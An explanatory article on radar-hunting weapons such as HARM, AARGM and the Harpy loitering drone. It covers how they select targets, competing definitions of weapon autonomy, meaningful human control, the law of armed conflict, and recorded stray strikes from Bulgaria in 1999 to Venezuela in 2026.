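# Radar-hunting weapons and other autonomous weapons in service: what their record shows about human control

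## How a weapon selects its own target, and what human control means

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Armed forces have fielded such weapons since the early 1980s, and most of them follow fixed rules rather than using anything like today's artificial intelligence. Two families account for most of the record. Radar-hunting weapons, also called anti-radiation weapons, home in on the radio waves that a radar sends out. The best known are the American HARM missile and the Israeli Harpy drone. Automatic defences, such as the land-based Patriot system and the Phalanx gun on warships, shoot down incoming missiles, rockets and aircraft. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had such defences in service or in development.

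States have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014. They disagree about which weapons the term covers and how much control people must keep over them. Both disputes depend on how a weapon finds its target, and radar homing is the simplest case.

### Homing on a radar

A radar must send out pulses of radio energy to work, because it detects objects by their echoes. Each pulse also reaches any other receiver within range, and a radar-hunting weapon carries such a receiver in its nose. This receiver is the weapon's seeker, the sensor that finds and follows a target. The seeker is passive, meaning that it only receives, so it emits nothing that the radar's crew could detect.

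When a signal arrives, the seeker measures its direction and the characteristics that differ between radar models, such as the frequency and the spacing of the pulses. A processor compares these measurements with a stored list of target types that people drew up before the flight. If the signal matches an entry, the guidance system turns the weapon towards the source and keeps correcting its course as new pulses arrive, until the warhead explodes at or near the antenna. Some of these weapons can also home on jammers, the transmitters that armies use to drown out an enemy's radar. Anything that sends out radio waves the weapon can detect is called an emitter.

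The seeker measures a radar signal, which carries no information about what stands beside the antenna. Two radars of the same model emit in much the same way, whichever army owns them. A passive seeker also obtains only a bearing, not a distance, and loses the bearing when the radar goes quiet. Crews who faced the Shrike, an early American missile, learned to switch off their radar when a missile was on its way and switch it on again later. To counter this, designers gave HARM an inertial navigation system, which tracks the missile's own movements so it can fly on towards the last known source, with an error that grows the longer the radar stays off. The British ALARM missile could hang from a parachute until the radar came back on, and Harpy can circle for hours.

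### Who picks the target

The same kind of seeker can be used under quite different forms of human control. Scharre and Horowitz classify these forms by what the person has decided.

A person may pick one radar and fire at it. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, described such a shot in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a 2026 interview with Schneider. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is in a certain place and is a lawful target launches the missile. After some distance the missile's seeker turns on and detects a radar, and the missile flies into it. Horowitz said that after launch there is "no human supervision or control of any kind", and that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

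This is a fire-and-forget weapon, which neither needs nor allows guidance after launch. Some seekers lock on to the target before launch. Others lock on in flight, and then the pilot's choice of target holds only if the intended radar is the one match in the seeker's view when it turns on. Crews try to ensure this through tactics and timing. The practice dates back at least to the Second World War, when submarine crews fired the German Zaunkönig torpedo at ships they had already found. The torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before its receivers began to pick up propeller noise.

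In another arrangement, a person picks an area and the weapon searches it. A loitering munition, an expendable drone with a warhead, does this by circling until it attacks. Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The person who launches it knows the target class, the kind of object it is set to attack, but not which radar it will hit or whether it will hit one.

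HARM and Harpy differ mostly in endurance. By Scharre and Horowitz's figures, a Harpy with a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. A HARM covers at most 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, and is in the air for about four and a half minutes. They conclude that a crew must know of a specific radar before firing a HARM, since a missile with so little time to search would otherwise be wasted. This is convincing as a description of sensible use, but it does not guarantee that the missile will hit the radar the crew had in mind. If that radar shuts down and another of a listed type is transmitting nearby, the missile could still hit the wrong one despite its short flight.

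A person switches on an automatic defence, and it then fires at whatever meets its criteria. Phalanx can work this way when too many missiles are coming in for the crew to handle one by one. The American Aegis system on ships and the Patriot on land have similar modes. Operators watch and can halt the firing. Scharre and Horowitz concede that an operator may be too slow to prevent a first wrong shot, but the operator can prevent later ones, and the crew can disable the hardware by hand because they are on the same ship or base.

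Writers on the subject call these arrangements human "in the loop" (the person picks the radar), "out of the loop" (the person picks the area) and "on the loop" (the person supervises the defence). The labels are useful but leave out important differences. For example, a pilot "in the loop" has no control over a HARM after firing it, but a sailor "on the loop" can still turn off a Phalanx.

### Two definitions and one missile

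The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs these weapons in the American forces, classes a weapon as autonomous if, once someone has switched it on, it can select and attack targets without "further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank.

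The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of armed conflict, uses similar words but explains them differently. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), "without human intervention" means that, after a person activates the weapon, information from its sensors triggers the use of force based on a generalised "target profile". The ICRC lists electromagnetic signals among the triggers. The technology can be crude, and the ICRC counts mines as autonomous weapons, whereas the American directive excludes them.

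Suppose a pilot fires a radar-hunting missile towards an air-defence site that was transmitting a minute earlier. The seeker comes on in flight and detects a signal that matches one on its list, and the missile homes on it. The Department of Defense directive classes this missile as semi-autonomous, a category that includes "fire and forget" munitions that lock on after launch, provided that crews rely on procedures to maximise the probability that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view. The same missile looks autonomous under the ICRC's wording, because a signal of a certain type, received after launch, triggers the strike.

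That second classification is an inference, since the ICRC does not name such missiles. The ICRC also makes an exception that could cover some of them: autonomy in "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. If the seeker had locked on to that one radar before launch, the missile would probably fall outside both definitions. The disagreement is easier to document with sensor-fuzed munitions, which scatter small warheads that home on vehicles. The ICRC lists them as autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz, whose definitions closely follow the American ones, treat them as ordinary guided weapons because a crew has to know which group of tanks it is attacking.

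So the American test depends on what the operator chose and intended, while the Red Cross test depends on what triggers the strike. A newer Red Cross position paper (ICRC, 2026) describes weapons that "can select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention", which is nearly the American wording. But its explanation still relies on sensor triggers and target profiles, so the two tests remain different.

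Harpy is easier to classify. It attacks a class of target that no operator has narrowed down to particular radars, which makes it autonomous on the ICRC's test and, as Noah Tan put it in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), arguably so on the Pentagon's. Tan also gives an example that is harder to classify under the Pentagon's definition. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one at a time, or whether the human choice of "a particular formation" stopped applying when the formation broke up. The wording may change, because in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update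 of the directive within 90 days.

### Meaningful human control

Defining the weapons does not settle how much human control is enough. The usual name for that standard comes from the British campaign group Article 36, whose 2013 paper *Killer Robots* replied to the UK government. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine paper had called it "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensors, and had judged that such a weapon could be lawful. The doctrine also described some autonomous operation as "probably achievable now" where targets were easy to tell apart and the surroundings uncluttered, and it cited data from ALARM, the radar-hunting missile, as relevant experience.

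Article 36 answered that a promise of "human control" means little until somebody specifies it. It demanded "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set at least three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting an object as a target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. The group accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for fresh thought about target and context.

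*Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that as the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", so that some meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over critical functions. The difference is large in practice, because an air force can closely control Harpy as a system, through training, storage and launch authority, and still have no knowledge of the individual attack. The US Department of Defense uses a different standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting.

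Scharre and Horowitz object that strict versions of the standard compare new weapons with an idealised past. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it and relies on radar data and on coded radio replies that mark friendly aircraft. A catapult crew could not recall a stone after releasing it. They warn that a strict reading of one set of minimum standards, proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, would ban weapons that armies have used for centuries. The objection counts against any rule that requires operators to see the target live and be able to recall the weapon in every case. It is weaker against Article 36's first requirement, because a catapult crew did at least know where they were aiming.

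In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) divided human control into measures that an outsider can look for. Some restrict the weapon itself: the type of target, the time and area of operation, the scale of its effects, and the means of deactivating it. Others restrict the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. A third set allows a person to supervise the weapon and step in. The legal standard they apply is that the user must be reasonably certain of the attack's effects and able to limit them. Article 36 had earlier been more sceptical of limits set in advance. It argued that a person will always set the parameters of a mission and that this alone "is clearly not sufficient human control".

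Four of these elements can be checked against the record of almost any weapon: what the person knows, how the target class is limited, how far and how long the weapon may act, and whether anyone can stop it.

| | HARM, fired at one radar | Harpy, sent to search an area | Phalanx or Patriot in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person knows | The radar and its approximate position | The area and the target class | The approaching objects, as the system displays them |
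| Limit on the target class | Emitters that match the stored list | Radars that match the stored criteria | Objects that meet programmed criteria |
| Distance and time | Up to 90 km, about four and a half minutes | Up to 500 km, 2.7 hours or more | Within range of the ship or base, while the mode is on |
| Stopping it | Not after launch | Not after launch, as Scharre and Horowitz class it | Yes, though perhaps not before the first shot |

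Most autonomous weapons in service are towards the right of the table. According to the ICRC, militaries generally use them only against military objects, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene. Harpy is an exception on the last point, and the ICRC lists the growth of "offensive" loitering munitions among the trends that may weaken these limits.

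### The law that applies

The law of armed conflict, or international humanitarian law, has no general rule on autonomous weapons, but it does have rules on attacks. The main written source of those rules is the First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel are not parties to the Protocol, but both accept its basic principles as binding custom.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. An object can be a military objective because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A house becomes one through use if soldiers fire from it, and may stop being one when they leave. Other objects are military objectives by nature because they are military in character, and the ICRC gives enemy missiles, military radars and warships as examples. This category suits a machine that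 recognises types of object, because their status seldom depends on how people are using them at the time. The machine can still select the wrong target if its list of target types is wrong, or if a civilian or friendly radar emits a similar signal.

Proportionality forbids an attack that the attacker expects to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. No formula determines what is excessive. Article 36 stressed that this takes a moral judgement, and lawyers disagree about what to count. A radar-hunting seeker contributes almost nothing to that judgement, because it can match a signal to an air-defence radar but cannot detect that the radar is on a hospital roof, as in Horowitz's example. A pilot who fires at a known site can consider its surroundings beforehand, but a commander who sends a Harpy into an area has to make the judgement some hours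 ahead, for every place where a matching radar might appear.

Precautions are the practical steps that the law requires of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". These people must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The duty falls on people, and the ICRC insists that it stays with them however much of the technical work a machine does. If nobody can call the weapon back, they must take all these precautions before launch.

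## The HARM missile: stray shots over Bulgaria and the limits added afterwards

The High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile (HARM) is the usual example of a weapon that a pilot aims at one radar and then cannot call back. American forces first used it in combat in 1986. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, put production at about 22,000 missiles, according to AFCEA's *Smart Missile Ready for Action*, a trade-magazine article about a later upgrade. Because a person normally picks the target, HARM is a good test of how far that choice controls what the missile hits.

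### From Shrike to HARM

In the early 1960s the Soviet SA-2, a surface-to-air missile guided by ground radar, made bombing raids much more dangerous. Crews could attack an SA-2 battery only by flying close to it with bombs or short-range missiles. China Lake, the US Navy's weapons development centre, proposed a missile that would home on the battery's radar, so pilots could fire from farther away without knowing exactly where the radar was. Naval Gazing's *Aircraft Weapons* (2019), a history of radar-homing missiles, describes the first, Shrike, as an air-to-air missile with a new seeker, warhead and motor. American aircraft used it over Vietnam almost as soon as it entered service.

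Shrike had serious limits. Each seeker covered one band of radar signals, so planners had to guess which radars a raid would meet and load the matching missiles. The seeker's field of view was so narrow that the pilot had to launch on an almost perfect line. It also had no memory of a signal, so a radar crew could defeat it by switching off the radar. The single band and narrow view weakened the weapon, but they also meant that it could hit little except the kind of radar the aircrew expected, roughly where they expected it.

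The Navy developed Standard ARM in a year from a ship-launched missile, and it had twice Shrike's range. Its second version added a seeker that covered many bands and a simple memory circuit that kept the missile on course after the radar went silent. It cost about 30 times as much as Shrike, so the older missile stayed in wide use into the 1980s. Work on HARM began in 1969 and took fifteen years. The Navy and Air Force wanted a broadband seeker, a better warhead and more speed, since a faster missile leaves the radar crew less time to switch off. A later software update let HARM home on jammers too. Each of these steps let the missile attack more kinds of emitter over a larger area, and the pilot's aim restricted its possible targets less.

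Crews can fire HARM in several ways, which differ in how much the crew knows about the target. Against a radar at a known site, the aircraft lobs the missile on a high arc and the seeker switches on over the target. Naval Gazing gives a range of 80 nautical miles (about 150 kilometres) for this shot, while Peck (2026), in *US Navy seeks to boost production of new anti-radar missile*, gives up to 80 miles (about 130 kilometres), depending on the aircraft's altitude. Both figures are well above the 90 kilometres on which Scharre and Horowitz based their argument that HARM has little time to search. Crews also fire pre-emptively at a site where they expect a radar to come on while the missile is in the air, so they know a position but have no signal to confirm it.

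When a radar comes on unexpectedly, the aircraft's warning receiver or the missile's own seeker picks up the signal, and the pilot fires at its source. HARM can turn towards a radar behind the aircraft, though this shortens its range. A self-defence shot works the same way but is more hurried, because a radar has locked on to the aircraft and a missile may be about to follow. The pilot has good evidence that the target is a hostile air-defence radar but almost no time to consider what surrounds it.

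HARM worked very well in the 1991 Gulf War. Lambeth (2002), in *Kosovo and the Continuing SEAD Challenge* (SEAD is the suppression of enemy air defences), reports that the American-led coalition fired more than 500 HARMs in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, emissions from Iraq's air-defence radars had fallen by 95 per cent because Iraqi crews had learned that switching them on risked an attack. American pilots announced a launch with the code word "Magnum", and according to Naval Gazing they soon found that just saying it on an open radio channel made enemy crews shut down their radars. The war also saw an early case of friendly fire, when a HARM homed on the tail radar of an American B-52 bomber and hit it. The bomber returned to base and was later named *In HARM's Way*.

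The Iraqi reaction points to a conflict between the missile's purpose and its guidance. A crew that switches off its radar for fear of HARM can no longer use it to guide their own missiles, so the shot has suppressed the battery as intended. But the HARM still in the air has lost the signal it was following.

### The missile that reached Sofia

NATO began its air campaign against Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999. The Yugoslav crews dispersed their batteries and used their radars sparingly, with tactics Iraqi crews had developed under American patrols during the 1990s. An American officer whom Lambeth quotes said the crews would transmit for 20 seconds and then shut down. A HARM flying at 1,200 kilometres an hour, the minimum speed Scharre and Horowitz give, covers less than seven kilometres in 20 seconds. At twice that speed it covers about 13. A missile fired from farther away would arrive after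 the radar had shut down.

On the evening of Wednesday 28 April, a Yugoslav radar near the Bulgarian border locked on to a NATO fighter, and the pilot fired a HARM in self-defence. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said the next day that the radar had switched off and the missile had "strayed from its target and unintentionally landed in Bulgaria". It wrecked a house in a suburb about five kilometres from the centre of Sofia. The house was empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*, and no one was injured.

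One report puts the house 40 miles (about 65 kilometres) from the Yugoslav border, and the other puts it 30 miles (about 50 kilometres) away. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that a HARM without a signal would fly to the end of its 30-mile range and then fall. If the fighter fired from over Yugoslavia, the missile must have flown farther than that, which fits the longer ranges given above. It would have taken at most about three minutes to fly from the border to Sofia.

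Some of these analysts suspected that the Yugoslav crew might have set a trap by provoking a shot close to the border and then switching off its radar on purpose. They had no proof, and a crew with a missile on its way had reason to switch off anyway. Such a trap could still work, because a radar crew can influence where the missile goes by choosing when to switch off, while the pilot has no influence after firing.

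NATO apologised, and Shea said commanders would consider how to make such events less likely. Bulgaria's interior minister, Bogomil Bonev, said the country would sue the pilot for the damage. On NATO's account, the pilot does not seem to have done anything wrong. The target was a single hostile radar, a military objective by nature, and it was threatening the aircraft. Under today's Pentagon directive, the shot would count as semi-autonomous because an operator had selected the target. Bulgaria also proposed lights along its western border to help allied pilots see it, radar equipment that could identify aircraft, and an air corridor for NATO.

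The strike on the house near Sofia was one of a series. In a written answer to the British parliament on 7 June, Baroness Symons said that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria since the start of the conflict (Hansard, 1999). NATO had admitted that five came from its own aircraft, in error, and the British government believed that the sixth was Yugoslav. None caused injuries. Symons did not give the missile types, so it is uncertain how many of the five were HARMs.

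NATO aircraft fired at least 743 HARMs in the campaign. Even if all five of the admitted strays were HARMs, only about one in 150 came down in Bulgaria. That figure does not measure how often HARMs went astray, because most missiles that lost their target would have fallen inside Yugoslavia and so do not appear in the British count.

### What 743 missiles achieved

HARM had some effect as a threat. Yugoslav batteries fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles in 78 days and shot down two NATO aircraft. By Lambeth's account, they launched most of the missiles from fixed sites without any radar guidance. Fear of HARM must be part of the reason, although jamming, towed decoys and evasive flying also kept NATO's losses low.

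The HARM did badly at destroying missile batteries. In the last week of the campaign, NATO could confirm that its weapons of all kinds had destroyed only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. McLaughlin writes in *Hostile Airspace*, a US Air Force history of the campaign, that the defenders fired as many missiles on the last day as on the first. The threat kept NATO's fighters above 15,000 feet for most of the war.

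Crews fired well over half of the HARMs, more than 370 missiles, pre-emptively at places where they expected a radar to come on. A substantial number of these shots were around Belgrade. Many of the other shots were responses to brief radar signals, and Lambeth cites a report that these came too late to protect anyone. By the time an F-16 had detected preparations for a launch and its HARM had reached the battery, the enemy missile had already reached the aircraft it was aimed at.

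Commanders and governments restricted attacks on air defences, and Lambeth describes how this hampered the attacks. Crews needed approval from the air operations centre before they could strike a battery that appeared without warning, and many batteries had left by the time approval came. NATO never gave political clearance to attack the most troublesome early-warning radars in Montenegro, so the Yugoslav side usually knew when raids were coming. Rules against civilian damage often prevented crews from attacking from the best direction. These controls worked when a target stayed in place long enough for crews to ask permission, but a self-defence shot like the one on 28 April leaves no time to ask.

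### From rules of engagement to zones in the missile

The limits on HARM became stricter during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program*, a 2003 report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), states that the rules of engagement, the orders on when and against what crews may use force, "greatly restricted the weapon's use". DOT&E, which judges whether new weapons work under realistic conditions, attributed the restriction to deficiencies in HARM. It did not list them, but said the successor would cope better with radars that shut down and would take target information from other sensors. Despite these rules, an American F-16 attacked a US Patriot battery during the same war.

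Orders like these can prevent a launch but have no effect on a missile already in flight, so engineers began to build limits into the missile itself. An exclusion zone is a programmed area in which the missile must not search or strike, and an impact zone is the area in which it must come down. Both require the missile to track its own position. Older HARMs used mechanical gyroscopes, whose errors grow during flight. The upgrades replaced these with fibre-optic gyroscopes and a GPS receiver, and added a processor that combines the missile's position with the seeker's measurements.

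The United States, Germany and Italy jointly developed one such upgrade. *HARM Upgrade Live Fire Success*, a notice from the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), describes a test in which the missile had to detect that a target lay outside its impact zone and switch to a second target inside it. The missile did so, passed close enough to the simulated radar for the warhead to be lethal, and landed within the zone.

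Raytheon built another version with the US Air Force that could store four regions, each with up to 25 exclusion zones. In AFCEA's example, the missile could attack targets on one side of a road and avoid a hospital on the other. If the radar stopped transmitting, the missile could go to an alternate target the crew had already loaded. Jeff Wadsworth, Raytheon's programme director, recommended entering all this before the mission to reduce the pilot's workload. AFCEA traces the upgrade to Kosovo and the Gulf War, where radars often stood near schools and hospitals. It does not mention the missiles that fell on Bulgaria.

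The test closest to the real problem involved the AGM-88F, a later version for the US Air Force. An F-16 fired the missile at a target while a decoy emitter was transmitting inside an exclusion zone. The missile ignored the decoy and flew on to the target. According to FlightGlobal, such a zone could represent friendly forces, civilians or a country outside the war. An older HARM might have turned towards the decoy, so the test demonstrated a new limit, but a commander cannot judge from one successful shot how often that limit will hold.

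### Eight shots

The US Navy chose a different successor, the AGM-88E AARGM (Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile), which it developed with Italy. AARGM keeps HARM's motor and warhead but has a new guidance section. It homes passively on the radar's signal at first, then switches on its own small radar to find the battery's vehicles, so it can still hit a battery that has switched off its radar. Planners can set impact zones and avoidance zones to reduce the risk of friendly fire. In its last seconds, the missile transmits data that help commanders judge whether it hit.

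DOT&E had foreseen problems with the AARGM trials as early as 2003. No test range could yet imitate enemy equipment well enough to check whether the missile could distinguish between targets. The Navy had also set aside so few missiles that a single failure would leave few spares for a repeat test.

In the first full trials, which ended in 2012, the Navy fired 12 missiles. DOT&E judged the weapon suitable (roughly, reliable enough for service) but not effective, because its shortfalls "largely negate its ability to accomplish its mission". The details are classified. Just before two of the shots, the Navy told DOT&E that the planned scenario would probably defeat the missile. It then changed the scenario without DOT&E's consent and fired. DOT&E counted both shots as failures.

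A software upgrade called Block 1 was meant to fix the missile's problems. In trials from 2014 to March 2017, crews fired eight live missiles, and two landed far from their targets and did them little or no damage. DOT&E traced both misses to classified accuracy problems. In June 2016 it withdrew its approval of the test plan, and in its report for that year it called the missile neither effective nor suitable. The Navy's programme office answered that AARGM met all its key performance parameters, the core requirements for the programme. Navy leaders agreed and planned to release the software in 2017 without completing operational tests or correcting most of the problems.

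By the time they released it in July 2017, DOT&E had changed part of its verdict. The 2017 edition of DOT&E's *AGM-88E Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile (AARGM) Program* still rated AARGM unsuitable, because the missile had a serious failure every 33 hours on average and the requirement was 72. DOT&E now considered the trials too limited for a formal judgement on effectiveness, but still expected the missile to be ineffective against advanced air defences. The Navy had run the current version of the software for only 24 of the 234 test hours. The programme had made changes to correct the two misses, but it fired no more missiles to test the changes before release.

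Two failures in eight shots is a rate of 25 per cent, but eight shots are too few to estimate the missile's failure rate precisely. If every shot has the same probability of failure, independent of the others, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for that probability runs from about 3 to 65 per cent. At 3.2 per cent, two or more failures in eight shots would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time. At 65 per cent, two or fewer would be equally rare.

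DOT&E wanted at least five more shots, for a total of 13. Even if all five had succeeded, the interval for the failure rate would only have narrowed to between 2 and 45 per cent. The programme also went through five versions of the software during the trials, so the shots were not alike. DOT&E's criticism had a better basis than the count, because its analysts had examined the two misses and found specific causes. But failure in these trials meant missing the intended target. The public reports give no figure for how often a missile came down in an area it was supposed to avoid. A commander would need that figure to rely on such an area near a city.

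### More range, and a wider set of targets

The newest version, the AGM-88G AARGM-ER (for "extended range"), puts AARGM's guidance in a new body with a larger motor. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and Northrop Grumman Conduct New AARGM-ER Live-Fire Test* (2026), it will have roughly double the range and speed of its predecessor. The Navy fired three in the 2025 fiscal year, and one shot succeeded. DOT&E's report on that year, *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile*, found the data too limited for even a preliminary judgement. It also noted that the Navy planned to put the missile into service before formal operational tests began.

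In one of the two failed shots, safety staff at the test range terminated the missile after its release. Staff can therefore stop a radar-hunting missile in flight, at least on a range with the right equipment. Combat crews cannot abort a HARM after launch. Giving them that ability would require a long-range radio link that an enemy cannot easily jam or imitate. That is a serious engineering problem, but the lack of an abort command reflects a design choice as well as physical limits.

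In April 2026 the Navy said it would pause purchases of the AARGM-ER in fiscal year 2027. According to TWZ's *Navy Still Pushing To Field New AARGM-ER Radar-Busting Missile This Year*, a spokesperson said the service still aimed to have the missile operational in September and had a backlog of more than 150 to clear. Peck reports that in July the Navy asked companies whether they could supply up to 600 of another radar-hunting missile each year, twice the number in its February notice. The July notice left out February's question about attacking targets in the air. A missile built to home on radars in flight would need a reliable way to avoid hitting friendly aircraft, as happened with the B-52.

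Japan wants AARGM-ER for use at sea. Takahashi (2026), in *Japan Seeks AARGM-ER to Suppress Enemy Warship Air Defenses*, reports that the country's air force chief described it on 1 September as a way to weaken enemy warships' defences during anti-ship attacks. The US Navy had already hit a moving target at sea with one in November 2022. But warships share the sea with merchant and neutral ships that also use radar. These ships move, so an exclusion zone drawn on a map cannot keep protecting them as it would a hospital.

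### Stray hits since 2022

The United States began supplying HARMs to Ukraine in 2022, and Ukrainian and American technicians had to adapt Soviet-designed fighters to carry them. Jennings's *Ukraine conflict* gives 30 August as the date of the first video of a Ukrainian MiG-29 firing one. A Pentagon official quoted in TWZ's *Ukrainian MiG-29s Are Firing AGM-88 Anti-Radiation Missiles* said Ukraine had used the missiles successfully.

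At about six in the evening on 26 September 2022, a HARM hit the top floor of a five-storey block of flats in Kramatorsk, a city under Ukrainian control, and wounded three civilians. *A U.S.-made missile went astray in Ukraine, injuring civilians*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, says reporters inspected the debris the next morning. One piece carried an assembly number for a circuit card used only in the AGM-88B, a version of the HARM. American officials had no sign that Russia had captured any HARMs, so Ukrainian forces almost certainly fired it. The front was some 30 kilometres away, near Lyman. The reporters could not establish the missile's target or why it hit the building. It may have missed its target and flown on, found no radar and run out of fuel, or malfunctioned.

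An American officer said the missile almost certainly came from old surplus stocks. The AGM-88B dates from before the satellite navigation upgrades, so this one had no zone restrictions unless someone had modified it. Ukraine has since begun to replace its HARMs with its own attack drones, and Peck suggests the reason may simply be that it received too few missiles.

The first death in this record came in January 2026, when a missile hit a block of flats in the coastal town of Catia La Mar during the American operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Africanews' *Venezuela deals with aftermath of US strikes on Catia La Mar* (2026) reported that the authorities had confirmed at least one civilian death. Airwars, a group that documents civilian harm from military action, names the woman who died as Ms Gonzalez and cites a Bellingcat investigation that identified parts of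 an AGM-88 in the building. According to OSMP's *Inside the Strike*, an entry in an archive of weapon remains, the evidence included a type of tail fin found only on AGM-88 missiles.

The evidence that the missile was American is strong. An analyst told Bellingcat that Venezuela has no AGM-88s, and Airwars reports that photographers recorded US Navy aircraft carrying AARGMs in the region in the weeks before the operation. Satellite images suggest that launchers for the Buk, a Russian-made surface-to-air missile, stood at a military base about 500 metres from the flats, so it is plausible that the missile was fired at the Buk battery's radar. The fragments do not show whether the missile missed, malfunctioned or followed a signal, or what zones, if any, planners had set.

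Even American squadrons carry a mixture of old and new missiles. The Aviationist (2026) identified a Navy jet carrying two AGM-88C HARMs and two AARGMs in photographs from the American air campaign against Iran in March 2026. The basic AGM-88C lacks the satellite navigation that zones require. A crew with this load would have to remember which missiles had which limits, and choose between them while a radar was locked on to their jet.

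### What a zone can prevent

A zone in which the missile ignores signals helps most when an emitter is somewhere the missile should not strike. Planners can set one around a friendly battery or a civilian airport, or along a border, if they know the location. Such a zone could keep a missile from homing on a radar in Bulgaria. By NATO's account, however, the radar that the missile was following had gone silent, and no signal drew it to Sofia, so an instruction to ignore Bulgarian emitters would not have helped. Preventing that kind of failure requires accurate navigation, so that the missile can fly on to the radar's last known position, and an impact zone or alternate target to keep it on the right side of the border.

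Planners can only protect what they know about. A clinic that opened last month will not be on the list, and a friendly unit may have moved since the briefing. The limit of 25 exclusion zones per region would not cover every school and hospital in a large city individually, so planners would have to merge them into bigger zones or leave some out. For a self-defence shot, the zones must be ready before take-off. Part of the control over the attack therefore moves from the pilot, who sees the situation but has no time to plan, to planners who must guess what it will be some hours ahead.

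A zone does not determine which radar the missile hits inside the permitted area. If two matching radars are transmitting there, the missile may hit either one, including the one on the school roof in Horowitz's example if nobody has marked the school.

The missile must also be working properly. A fault that sends it far from its target, as happened in two of eight shots, may also send it into a forbidden area. At Catia La Mar the flats were about 500 metres from the launchers, so an ordinary miss could have reached them whatever the planners had entered. Jamming is another risk. *Jamming JDAM*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, discusses leaked American documents which indicate that Russian jamming may be making satellite-guided bombs miss in Ukraine. A missile that relies on the same satellites could misjudge which side of a boundary it is on. In January 2026 the Navy tested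 AARGM-ER's ability to navigate without GPS and reported that the test succeeded.

Exclusion zones also give the enemy somewhere to hide radars. If a commander always excludes hospitals, an opponent who knows this can park a radar beside one, and AFCEA reports that Iraqi and Serbian forces often did so deliberately. The missile will not attack that radar unless someone removes the zone, so in this case at least, a person who knows the hospital is there has to decide before launch whether to put it at risk.

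## Harpy: a drone that waits for a radar to switch on

A radar crew can often outlast a HARM by switching off for a few minutes. Harpy, a propeller-driven drone from the state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can stay in the air for hours, so switching off briefly no longer helps. It carries a warhead of about 32 kilograms and destroys itself when it attacks. Aviram (2025), in *Loitering Munitions (Explosive UAVs)*, a paper for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls it the first operational system of its kind.

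With a Harpy overhead, a radar crew can stay silent and let enemy aircraft pass, or transmit and risk an attack. IAI advertises the result as "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace".

### From launch to dive

According to CEPA, an American think tank, a person selects before launch the area in which the drone will circle and the range of radio frequencies in which it may find a target. Within that range, the stored criteria narrow the search to certain types of radar. The crew do not have to enter a target position, and IAI advertises that they can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

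The drone launches from a canister on land or on a ship and flies to its area. Most loitering munitions use satellite navigation for this stage. *HARPY*, a product page from IAI's American partner Palladyne AI, also lists missions without satellite signals, by day or night, in any weather and for up to nine hours.

Over the area, the seeker finds and tracks a matching signal without human involvement, as Aviram notes. The drone then dives at the radar from any direction, at a shallow or steep angle. IAI's October 2025 brochure, *HARPY*, recommends the vertical dive as the most lethal.

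Nobody confirms the target before the drone dives. The drone attacks any radar that meets its criteria, whether the radar belongs to a battery the planners have studied for weeks, a battery that arrived an hour ago, or a friendly unit that strayed into the area.

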